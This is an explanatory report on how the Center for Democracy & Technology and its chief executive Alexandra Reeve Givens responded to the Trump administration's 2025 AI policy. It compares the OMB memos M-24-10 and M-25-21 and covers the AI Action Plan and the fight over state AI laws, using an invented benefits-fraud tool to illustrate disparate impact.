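# Alexandra Reeve Givens and the Center for Democracy & Technology on the Trump administration's 2025 AI policy

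## CDT, Givens and the civil-rights safeguards in place before 2025

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan, nonprofit advocacy organisation in Washington that works on civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age. During 2025 its staff responded publicly to each main step of the Trump administration's AI policy: the revocation of President Biden's AI executive order, the AI Action Plan, and the order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing. Much of the argument concerned safeguards against discrimination by the government's own AI systems. Most of those safeguards dated only from 2024.

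Alexandra Reeve Givens is CDT's chief executive. According to CDT's biography, *Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), she began as a litigator, served as chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and then ran a technology law institute at Georgetown. In a Politico interview excerpted in CDT's *September U.S. Newsletter* (2025), she described CDT as a tech organisation but "at bottom a human rights organization". CDT is an advocacy group, and its statements on the administration's policy are arguments for a position. Many of them came from Givens's colleagues.

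### How a neutral-looking tool can discriminate

Givens (2023), in *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, used hiring as her main example when she explained the problem to a Senate committee. Vendors often build a hiring tool by analysing a company's successful employees and then looking for the same traits in applicants. If the company has mostly hired one kind of person, the tool learns to prefer similar applicants. One screening tool gave higher scores to résumés with the name Jared and the word "lacrosse". Amazon scrapped its own tool after discovering that it marked down résumés mentioning women's colleges or women's sports teams.

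Givens said government agencies use similar software to check identities, detect fraud and decide who is eligible for benefits. She warned that a bad system can lead to a false accusation of fraud and the loss of benefits that support a family.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a federal agency buys a tool that scores benefit applications for likely fraud, and withholds payment on every application the tool flags. The developer trained the tool on past investigations, from which it learned to associate frequent changes of address with fraud. People in group B move more often than people in group A because they rent more often. The invented numbers below count only honest applicants, so every flag is a mistake.

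| | Honest applicants | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Both | 10,000 | 260 | 2.6% |

An honest applicant in group B is four times as likely as one in group A to lose payment during an investigation, though an agency that looked only at the bottom row might be satisfied. The tool has no data on group membership, but address changes act as a proxy for it.

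The legal name for the harm at issue here is disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or tool looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group (one that anti-discrimination law covers, for instance by race or age) without adequate justification. A gap in the rates therefore isn't enough to establish disparate impact. The agency might answer that frequent movers commit more fraud and that nothing else catches it. But the developer might retrain the tool without address changes and find that the new version catches just as much fraud while wrongly flagging 225 people in group A (2.5%) and 30 in group B (3%). Total mistakes would hardly change, at 255 instead of 260, but the gap would nearly close. The agency would then find it much harder to justify keeping the first version.

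The applicant would have difficulty discovering any of this because she sees only one letter, not the table. Givens made the same point about job applicants, who often do not know that a tool has assessed them. She added that a flawed tool can spread discrimination much more widely than a single "bad apple" reviewer can.

### What an executive order and an OMB memo can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it, within the limits of the statutes that Congress has passed, but a later president can revoke it with a signature and needs no vote in Congress. Orders also tend to be general. The job of turning them into something a department can carry out often falls to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office responsible for the president's policies on the internal running of government. Its memoranda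 bind federal agencies. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call its AI memos "intermediate instruments", specific enough for an agency to follow and general enough to fit many agencies. (Friedler is not a detached observer: she contributed to the Biden-era memo while working at the White House.)

Congress told OMB to write guidance on government AI in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and again in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, before Biden did so in 2023. A later administration can therefore rewrite the guidance, but it must have some unless Congress changes the law. Revoking an order also does not cancel what agencies have done under it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* noted this about 2025, when Trump revoked the Biden order in January and OMB separately replaced the memo issued under it in April.

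### The Biden order and memo M-24-10

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in October 2023. Its civil-rights section mostly assigned tasks to agencies. Biden told the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of existing civil-rights law in cases involving AI, the health and agriculture departments to address automated systems in public benefits, and the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI. None of this created a new legal right against discrimination by algorithm. The most important instruction for the government's own systems went to OMB, which had to write minimum risk-management practices for "government uses of AI that impact people's rights or safety" (the order's wording, quoted by Friedler and Selbst).

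Those practices came from OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo of 28 March 2024 that officials know as M-24-10. The category that matters here is rights-impacting AI. A system belonged to it if its output served as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity, and if that decision had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on one of the following:

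- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, including fair access to education, housing, credit and employment;
- access to critical government resources or services.

A parallel category, safety-impacting AI, covered threats to life, the environment, infrastructure and strategic assets.

Young also attached a list of uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting. It included face recognition by police, risk assessments in immigration cases, tenant screening, hiring, eligibility for benefits and the detection of fraud in government services. The invented benefits tool would be on it. An agency's chief AI officer, a post that every agency now had to fill, could rebut the presumption with a documented risk assessment. The list covered tools that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is broader than "principal basis", so an agency could have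 argued that a flag influences a caseworker who reviews every file without being the principal basis for her decision.

If the presumption held, the agency had to meet several requirements before using the tool. It had to write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its expected benefit, the people it might harm and the quality of the data. It had to test the tool in realistic conditions and submit the results to a reviewer who had not been directly involved in building it. Because the tool was rights-impacting, the agency also had to consult affected communities and compare the tool's performance across demographic groups, as in the table above. Young told agencies to look for proxies as well. An agency that found disparities amounting to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias had to reduce them, and if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had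 to stop using the tool for decisions.

The agency also had to notify people when its use of the tool led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and tell them how to contact it and about any right to appeal. Where practicable, it had to have a person consider their challenge. Agencies generally had to let people opt out of the tool in favour of a human decision too, but Young exempted tools used only to detect fraud. An applicant in group B could therefore have contested a flag but could not have opted out of the tool.

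A chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would, on balance, weaken protection of people's safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct essential agency work. The officer had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The memo did not apply to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed the broad list of presumed uses but thought that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut it.

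Young also stated in a footnote that the memo governed agencies' own use of AI and created no rights or obligations for the public. An applicant whom the agency failed to notify could complain, but to win in court she would have needed a claim under a statute or the Constitution.

Unlike these binding duties, the AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published it in January 2023 on instructions from Congress, for companies as well as government. Its four functions are govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where and on whom a system will act), measure (test the system) and manage (deal with the risks found). The risks it covers include harmful bias. Young encouraged agencies to use the framework where the minimum practices left gaps, but did not require it.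 The framework's influence depends on organisations choosing to adopt its terms, which helps explain why proposed changes to its wording caused a dispute in 2025.

### What CDT asked for, and what OMB accepted

OMB had published a draft of the memo in November 2023 and invited comments. CDT (2023) called the draft's main safeguards essential and made about twenty pages of requests. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) responds to 208 written submissions and explains why OMB accepted or refused their requests.

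CDT's most far-reaching request was probably that chief AI officers be responsible for the risks of AI their agencies fund through grants, as well as AI the agencies use themselves. CDT pointed to public housing authorities that had spent federal safety grants on surveillance cameras, many with face recognition, and used them to catch tenants breaking lease terms and evict them. OMB replied that federal financial assistance was outside the memo's scope, and only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting grant criteria. This left a large gap in the safeguards, since states run much of the American benefits system with federal money.

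CDT got about half of what it wanted on waivers. It had asked for a strong presumption against them, clearer standards, and publication of the reasons for each. OMB agreed that chief AI officers should certify every year that each waiver was still valid and publish a summary with its justification. But OMB kept, word for word, the grounds for granting a waiver that CDT had quoted from the draft and criticised as too loose. CDT had more success with the list of presumed uses. The final list included surveillance of public-housing tenants, as CDT had proposed, and a range of immigration uses. It did not name interference with union organising, which CDT had also proposed, but it did name workplace surveillance.

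CDT's requests on bias testing were more technical, and OMB adopted less of what CDT asked for. An agency cannot fill in a table like the one above unless it knows who is in group B. CDT cited a review in which 21 of 25 agencies had named a lack of demographic data as a barrier to carrying out their equity plans. It asked for guidance on how agencies could lawfully collect such data or estimate it from surnames and addresses. OMB considered changes to its paperwork and privacy guidance to be outside the memo's scope, and other commenters did not want agencies storing more personal information. OMB settled on steps that agencies could take with data that was already readily available, so an agency could be required to compare groups without having a good way to do it.

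CDT also suggested requiring agencies or their vendors to search for a "less discriminatory algorithm", meaning one that is equally accurate but has a smaller gap, like the retrained tool in the example. CDT relied on research suggesting that such an alternative almost always exists and that looking for it generally costs little. The final memo required reducing disparities but not searching for a less discriminatory algorithm.

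CDT also wanted agencies to publish each impact assessment and link to it from their public inventories of AI uses. An earlier executive order had required these inventories, but CDT cited Stanford researchers who found that three in four of the agencies potentially subject to the requirement had not published one. Some of the published entries were only one line long. OMB declined to require broader publication of AI documentation, citing existing limits on disclosure, but from 2024 agencies had to mark which uses were rights-impacting and describe the risks.

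It is hard to tell how much of this CDT brought about. CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum on Advancing Governance, Innovation*, a joint list with eight other groups, attributes the requests for tighter waivers to most of the groups, and OMB did not name the commenters who persuaded it.

In *U.S. OMB lays the groundwork for federal AI usage with memo*, a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, CDT policy counsel Ridhi Shetty welcomed the final memo's requirement to consult the public but found its checks on waivers unclear. She hoped agencies would treat the policy as a minimum. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to make their systems comply or stop using them, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year. OMB had moved the deadline from 1 August, the date in the draft, after many commenters said agencies needed more time. The minimum practices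 had been mandatory for only fifty days when Biden left office, which was too short to show whether they worked.

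## January to April 2025: the Biden order is revoked and agency rules are rewritten

Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, in an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other directives. Friedler and Selbst point out that these included two orders on racial equity, one of which had supplied M-24-10's definition of algorithmic discrimination. The revocation immediately ended a requirement that companies building the most powerful AI models share details with the government before release. It changed little about agencies' own tools, because M-24-10 stayed in force and Congress still required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses.

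The order Trump signed three days later was the greater threat to the civil-rights safeguards. He told agencies to review what they had done under the Biden order and undo whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". He also called for an AI Action Plan and gave OMB sixty days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on buying AI.

### Givens's response

Givens told MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, that agencies had invested significant time in guidance that supported AI adoption while respecting people's rights and safety. She said this work was "largely in line with the priorities President Trump laid out" in his first term, and that everyone had an interest in adopting AI responsibly, with or without the order.

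She sounded even less alarmed in an Associated Press report from the same week, *Trump Rescinds Biden's Executive Order on AI Safety*: "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." The wording suggests that she spoke before Trump signed. She reasoned that agencies had already written the reports Biden asked for, and that anyone could build on them.

Other advocates were much angrier. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, called the repeal "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires" (Center for American Progress, *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) called removing the safeguards irresponsible and saw no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had held AI back.

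Givens may have had a practical reason for her tone, since a new administration is more likely to keep a safeguard that it can regard as its own. But "completed" was too strong a word for the civil-rights safeguards, because agencies had to keep following M-24-10 for as long as they used the tools it covered, and OMB was about to rewrite the memo.

### Did the safeguards match Trump's first-term policy?

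Trump's Executive Order 13859 of 2019 dealt mainly with research and competitiveness, though it also committed the government to protecting civil liberties and privacy. In memo M-21-06 of 2020, OMB asked agencies to consider fairness and non-discrimination when they regulated AI outside government. Neither document set rules for the AI tools that agencies themselves use to administer benefits.

Givens had a good case, because Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in the last weeks of his first term, covered agencies' own use of AI. Trump set out nine principles for that use, and the one headed "Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values" mentions civil rights. He also told agencies to inventory their AI uses and OMB to write a policy. Biden never rescinded the order, and in 2022 Congress told OMB to draw on its principles.

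The case is weaker for the specific protections. Executive Order 13960 did not require agencies to compare error rates between groups, tell applicants that a tool had counted against them, or let them opt out. Friedler and Selbst trace these duties to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 Biden White House paper, and find some of its sentences almost unchanged in M-24-10. Friedler helped write the Blueprint, but the shared wording is easy to check. Both presidents had endorsed civil rights as a principle, but Biden added most of the protections an individual could use.

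### What OMB kept and what it cut

On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). M-25-21 merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into a single category, high-impact AI, with one set of minimum practices.

| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Yes, in realistic conditions | Yes, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
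| Write an impact assessment, with independent review | Yes | Yes, and whoever accepts the risk must sign it |
| Compare results across demographic groups | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Reduce disparities | Yes, for unlawful discrimination or harmful bias | "Appropriate mitigations" for adverse impacts, including possible breaches of civil-rights law |
| Notify people of adverse decisions | Yes | No |
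| Offer human review of a challenge | Where practicable | "When appropriate", with a chance to appeal |
| Offer an opt-out | Generally, but not for fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Consult the public | Yes, including affected communities | A way to submit feedback, "where appropriate" |
| Stop using a non-compliant tool | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

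Friedler and Selbst were struck most by the continuity between the old and new memos. They found it hard to tell which cuts OMB intended as policy changes, because the new memo is about a third shorter and merging the categories made some passages redundant. They concluded that OMB probably narrowed its approach to discrimination deliberately, since the new memo dropped the words "equity" and "bias" and addressed only discrimination that was already illegal.

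The invented benefits tool, which wrongly flagged 2% of honest applicants in group A and 8% in group B, would still be high-impact. OMB kept fraud detection on its list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and an agency that withholds payment on every flag is plainly treating the flag as a principal basis for its decision. The agency would still have to test and assess the tool, but would no longer have to compare the two groups. A careful agency might still compare them, since it must document possible effects on civil rights, but another could report the overall rate of 2.6% and argue that this was enough. If someone discovered the gap, the agency might reply that it was lawful because frequent movers commit more fraud. In 2024 that reply would not have been enough, because agencies also had to reduce harmful bias.

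The applicant in group B can still ask for a human review, but the agency no longer has to tell her that its use of the tool led to the decision, so she may not know there is a tool to challenge.

A change to the list of presumed uses may matter more than any of these duties. OMB dropped Young's broader wording, "control or significantly influence", so the presumption now covers a listed use only if it already serves as a principal basis for a decision, which is nearly circular. If a caseworker reviewed every flagged file, the agency could conclude that her judgement was the principal basis, and none of the minimum practices would apply. OMB did warn that a tool can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision. It also required agencies to publish a summary of each decision to remove a listed use from the high-impact category.

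The second April memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing. OMB told agencies to write the minimum practices into contracts for high-impact uses, to buy American where they could, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Brookings cautioned that OMB memos bind agencies, not contractors, so much depends on the contracts agencies write. That matters for the benefits tool if its developer keeps the training data. M-25-21 still requires an agency without access to the data or the model to test another way, such as by giving the vendor test cases and checking the results.

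### On paper and in practice

Officials presented the memos as a cut in red tape. Lynne Parker of the White House science office, who had also worked on AI policy there under Biden and in Trump's first term, told MeriTalk that they would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". In a White House statement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a "widening gap" in the government's adoption of AI. Notices and group comparisons take staff time, so these reasons could justify some of the cuts, but they don't show that the cuts were worth what applicants lost.

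Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst, gave most of CDT's response. In FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government*, he said that on paper the guidance kept the "core AI governance requirements", but "it remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented". He told the IAPP that agencies would probably find the single category significantly easier to apply.

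The Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, was harsher. Wildgen's *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind* acknowledged the memo's commitment to trust, safety and fairness but objected that OMB had left out critical language on civil-rights enforcement and transparency. She was right about transparency for individual applicants, though OMB did keep public inventories and public summaries of waivers. Anex-Ries was right that the oversight procedures had survived. His quoted remarks in the three press reports do not mention the lost duty to notify people, which is surprising given how strongly Givens had emphasized that job applicants did not know a tool had assessed them. Press quotations are selective, and he may have raised it elsewhere.

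Anex-Ries was mainly worried about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk. CDT had already devoted a March newsletter to DOGE, *Responding to DOGE's Threats to Americans' Privacy and Security* (2025). Anex-Ries saw a "clear tension" between the memos' goals and reports that DOGE was feeding sensitive data into AI and using AI to help decide which federal employees should keep their jobs. If the reports were accurate, OMB's memos presumed this use of AI in employment decisions to be high-impact, because their list of such uses includes termination.

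OMB did not immediately answer when FedScoop asked how the guidance would apply to DOGE. Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of DOGE* described DOGE's use of federal data for AI as still unclear, and advocacy groups were filing freedom-of-information requests to find out. In 2026, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* noted that the agencies' inventories did not account for DOGE's AI efforts. CDT's alarm was reasonable, but those inventories cannot confirm or refute it.

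### The order against disparate-impact enforcement

On 23 April 2025 Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He said such liability "all but requires" employers and others to consider race and engage in racial balancing, as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025). He told agencies to make enforcement a low priority. According to The Leadership Conference's *Trump’s Executive Order*, he also pushed them to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift settlements already won. The attorney general was to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* reported.

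This made the narrowing in M-25-21 more serious. OMB had limited agencies' concern to unlawful discrimination, and twenty days later the president declared that the main legal theory for challenging a neutral-looking algorithm violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst say this plainly misstates current law. They add that disparate impact is much more important for algorithms than disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected trait). The benefits tool has no data on group membership, so a disparate treatment claim would probably fail.

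An executive order cannot repeal a statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Truth About Disparate Impact and Equity* stressed that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disparate-impact liability and that private plaintiffs can still sue. That is little help to applicants if a state runs the tool with federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot enforce its disparate-impact regulations. That leaves enforcement to the federal government, which Trump had told to hold back on such cases.

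A search for a CDT response to this order found none, though CDT may have published one.

### Whether agencies applied the rules

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices or stop using their high-impact tools. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed uses and moved four others out of deployment. The Labor Department reported that it had paused or ended every non-compliant use. The Energy Department relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them.

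Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security's high-impact tools include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. Anex-Ries found it "pretty concerning" that some agencies were still struggling to report progress, because they had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

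Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses listed as deployed in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about risk measures. This figure measures disclosure. An agency may test a tool without reporting the test, and agencies began publishing the inventories before the deadline. Brookings also matched uses across years. Of those that agencies had labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of those 32 cases, the agency explained that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision.

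FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Friedler told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be easier to ask whether a tool was part of the decision-making process at all. None of these figures shows whether any agency compared error rates between groups.

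In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, adopted a narrow reading of "high-impact". It advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the result. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but called the treatment of applicant evaluations the "most striking example" of his concerns. He said a tool could summarise a candidate and recommend a decision and still be exempt from the minimum practices.

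The exemption depends on officials having time for a real review. Two months later, an Agriculture Department IT official said cuts made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

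## July 2025: the AI Action Plan and the dispute over state laws

In comments dated 14 March 2025, CDT (2025) told the government what it wanted in the AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January. The White House received over 10,000 such comments, according to *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, an article by R Street, a free-market think tank that liked the final plan.

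CDT presented its requests as a continuation of Trump's first-term policy, much as Givens had in January. It wanted agencies to test their own systems for "potential biases based on protected characteristics", and to provide public notice and a chance to appeal when AI affects someone in a high-risk setting. Three weeks later, OMB dropped the duty to notify people. Anex-Ries's press remarks in April did not mention notice, but CDT had already raised it. CDT also wanted the Justice Department to accept that defendants have a right to know when AI has produced evidence or leads against them. It argued partly on practical grounds, saying that a biased police tool wastes investigators' time on the wrong suspect and that an agency that buys "snake oil" wastes public money.

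CDT called for NIST to develop voluntary standards for companies. It also called for enforcement of existing law by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and by the agencies responsible for particular industries.

The White House published the plan on 23 July. It matches some of CDT's requests and does the opposite of others. The text is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

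| CDT's request, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| NIST should build on its framework, with standards that cover discrimination | NIST should "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" |
| Agencies should test for bias by protected characteristic | No equivalent, but NIST should help agencies evaluate AI "for compliance with existing law" |
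| Agencies should give public notice and a chance to appeal | No equivalent |
| The FTC should act against AI products that are unfit for purpose or deceptively sold | Officials should check that past FTC investigations do not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation" |
| Sector agencies should issue guidance, adapt their rules and enforce them | Regulators should, over time, "explore the use of evaluations in their application of existing law" |
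| The government should support open models and not restrict their export | The government should "create a supportive environment for open models" |
| The government should invest in shared computing for researchers | Agencies should "build the foundations" for a lasting version of the existing pilot |
| The council of agencies' chief AI officers should continue | Agencies should "formalize" the council |

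CDT got much of what it wanted on open models, whose weights anyone can download. It had warned that restricting them would leave the field to developers in authoritarian countries, and the White House likewise wrote of their "geostrategic value". CDT's influence here is doubtful. CDT's footnotes cite Dean Ball, a writer who later joined the White House and helped draft the plan, so the two sides may already have agreed.

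CDT got almost nothing that would help an individual contest a decision. The White House instead credited OMB with "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration". It also did not explain in the plan how DOGE was using AI, although CDT had strongly urged it to.

CDT's request about the FTC fared worst. CDT wanted the FTC to pursue untested claims about AI tools, like the one the developer of the invented benefits tool would be making if it told agencies, without ever checking, that the tool was equally accurate for everyone. The White House asked for a review of investigations begun under Biden and of all the FTC's final orders, with the aim of changing or cancelling those that unduly burdened AI innovation. It didn't tell the FTC to ignore deception. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing service could generate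 fake product reviews.

### Jain's statement

In a statement for CDT on the day the plan came out, Samir Jain, its vice president of policy, called the plan "a missed opportunity" (reprinted in Iyer, 2025, *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*). He agreed that promoting innovation was important but said the plan "whiffs" because it lacked measures to ensure that people develop and use AI responsibly and address its potential harms.

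Jain considered other parts "actively detrimental". He said the administration should not hinder state officials who were responding to "real and documented harms", and saw no reason to weaken the NIST framework by deleting references to real risks. The plan also made a recommendation on buying "objective" language models, which Trump carried out that day in the "woke AI" order. Jain responded that the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth". He praised the plan's support for open models, its work on evaluating AI systems and its increased attention to their security, but found it "highly unbalanced" overall, with too much promotion and too little about how AI could harm people.

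That describes the plan's treatment of civil rights fairly, but the whole plan less fairly, since the White House also proposed work on biosecurity, deepfake evidence in court and responses to AI failures. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, thought the plan was ultimately about increasing oversight of AI systems while avoiding hard rules. He shared Jain's concern about the states.

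### What NIST would delete

The effect of the edit to the NIST framework depends on how broadly NIST reads its instructions. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) names diversity, equity and inclusion in a passage about staffing, which advises organisations to make them a priority in managing AI risk. Deleting that passage would leave intact the separate advice to evaluate systems for fairness and bias. But the framework also warns that AI without proper controls can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and it describes trustworthy systems as, among other things, fair "with their harmful biases managed". An official who wanted to could treat this language as DEI too.

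An agency following the narrowly edited version would still have a reason to compare the benefits tool's error rates of 2% and 8%. After a broad edit, it might not, and OMB's memo no longer requires the comparison either. The agency could still run the test, and discrimination that was illegal before would still be illegal, but the agency would no longer have a standard federal document to cite when a manager asked why the test was worth paying for.

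The references to misinformation matter more for chatbots than for tools that score applications. NIST's 2024 companion to the framework, which covers generative AI, discusses systems that produce or spread false information. If NIST deleted the references there too, developers would have less official advice on testing for that problem.

Voluntary guidance can also gain legal force when legislators refer to it. Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, as first passed, gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of the NIST framework. Under a provision like that, federal officials could lower what a state expects of companies by editing the framework, without any vote in the state.

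NIST does not appear to have made the edit yet. In August 2026 its website repeated the White House's instruction and described a revised version as "in progress", but the original summary, including the warning about inequitable outcomes, was still online. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, still listed the framework. NIST has also kept building on the framework, as CDT asked, and in April 2026 its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced a concept note for a version for operators of critical infrastructure. Jain was right that the plan called for weaker wording, but more than a year later nobody could measure the consequences.

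### The ten-year moratorium

His complaint about state officials had a longer history. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. It would bar states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text in IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*.

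This was serious for people the federal safeguards did not protect. OMB's memos had never covered private employers, or benefits tools that states run with federal money. CDT had noted in March that many states were adopting their own requirements for AI used by state agencies, and the moratorium might have stopped states from enforcing some of these too.

In its June newsletter, CDT (2025) reported that it and over 50 other groups had written to oppose the moratorium. They argued that automated systems are often biased against marginalised communities, and that the moratorium "could even prevent enforcement of state civil rights laws". The Leadership Conference organised what seems to be the same letter, and urged senators to remove the moratorium "no matter how it appears".

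CDT's claim holds for civil-rights provisions that single out AI, but probably not for general bans on discrimination. R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* pointed out that the provision's exceptions would still let a state enforce a requirement that applied in the same way to comparable systems without AI. A state that bans racial discrimination in all hiring could therefore probably have enforced the ban against an employer that used an algorithm. But some states write AI into their civil-rights statutes. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to require employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. No comparable duty applies to an employer who reads résumés by hand, so this part of the act would have been at risk. Losing such provisions would also make the general ban much harder to use, because employers would not have to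 tell applicants that a tool had assessed them.

At a retreat covered by IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*, Givens called the proposed moratorium on state AI enforcement a ten-year "free pass" and distinguished it from an attempt to harmonise the rules. She argued that nobody should stop states from protecting their citizens "if people at the federal or harmonized level aren't doing so".

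Under the Senate version, states that wanted certain federal broadband funds would have to accept the moratorium. Eric Null, also of CDT, objected that this would force states to choose between connecting communities and protecting residents from AI, and said that narrowing the moratorium would not fix it. On 25 June, CDT and dozens of other groups told Senate leaders that no version was acceptable. Their letter is probably Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which has the same date and makes the same argument.

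Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then proposed a compromise five-year ban with exceptions for some laws, such as those protecting children. Blackburn abandoned it within days and co-sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, which passed 99–1. *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) reported Givens's response that a Congress not "prepared to step up to the plate" should leave states free to deal with the problem. Givens saw the vote as a sign of how unpopular unregulated AI was in both parties, and hoped congressional leaders would now take AI harms seriously.

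The vote was a weaker endorsement of state regulation than its margin suggests. Blackburn had supported a five-year ban only days earlier, and Senator Maria Cantwell, her Democratic co-sponsor, said the result would let senators work together on a new federal framework. A senator could vote against the moratorium and still want federal law to override state laws later, on better terms.

### Funding as pressure, and the case for one national rule

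Three weeks later the White House took up the issue again in the Action Plan. It told agencies with AI-related discretionary funding to "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions", and to limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to look into whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work. It added that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

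Under the plan, a state can keep its AI laws but risks losing grants. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports complained in Iyer's collection that it was unclear which laws officials would consider burdensome and which funds were at stake. A legislator drafting a bill on hiring algorithms would have to guess, and might drop a modest notice requirement to be safe. Cody Venzke of the ACLU questioned whether the president could put such a condition on funding without a statute, given that Congress had just rejected the moratorium.

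Supporters had a reasonable worry about differing state rules. A company that sells one hiring tool nationwide might face an annual audit in one state and a duty to notify applicants in the next, and each state might define a covered tool differently. Large vendors can afford the lawyers more easily than start-ups can. R Street warned Congress of a "proliferating patchwork of parochial AI regulations" and urged it to act quickly. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, welcomed the plan's approach, in which government helps where it can and otherwise stays out of the way. He blamed Europe's lack of a serious tech sector on its rush to regulate. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, said that beating China required removing "regulatory frictions" as well as building infrastructure, but added that Americans would need to see benefits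 such as better healthcare.

CDT did not dispute the goal of American leadership. It argued in March that businesses and the public adopt AI when they trust it, and that adoption in turn funds more innovation. The Action Plan offers some support for this argument. It attributes slow adoption in sectors such as healthcare partly to distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", but also to complex regulation. None of these statements included an estimate of how much state laws slow companies down or how much safeguards speed up adoption.

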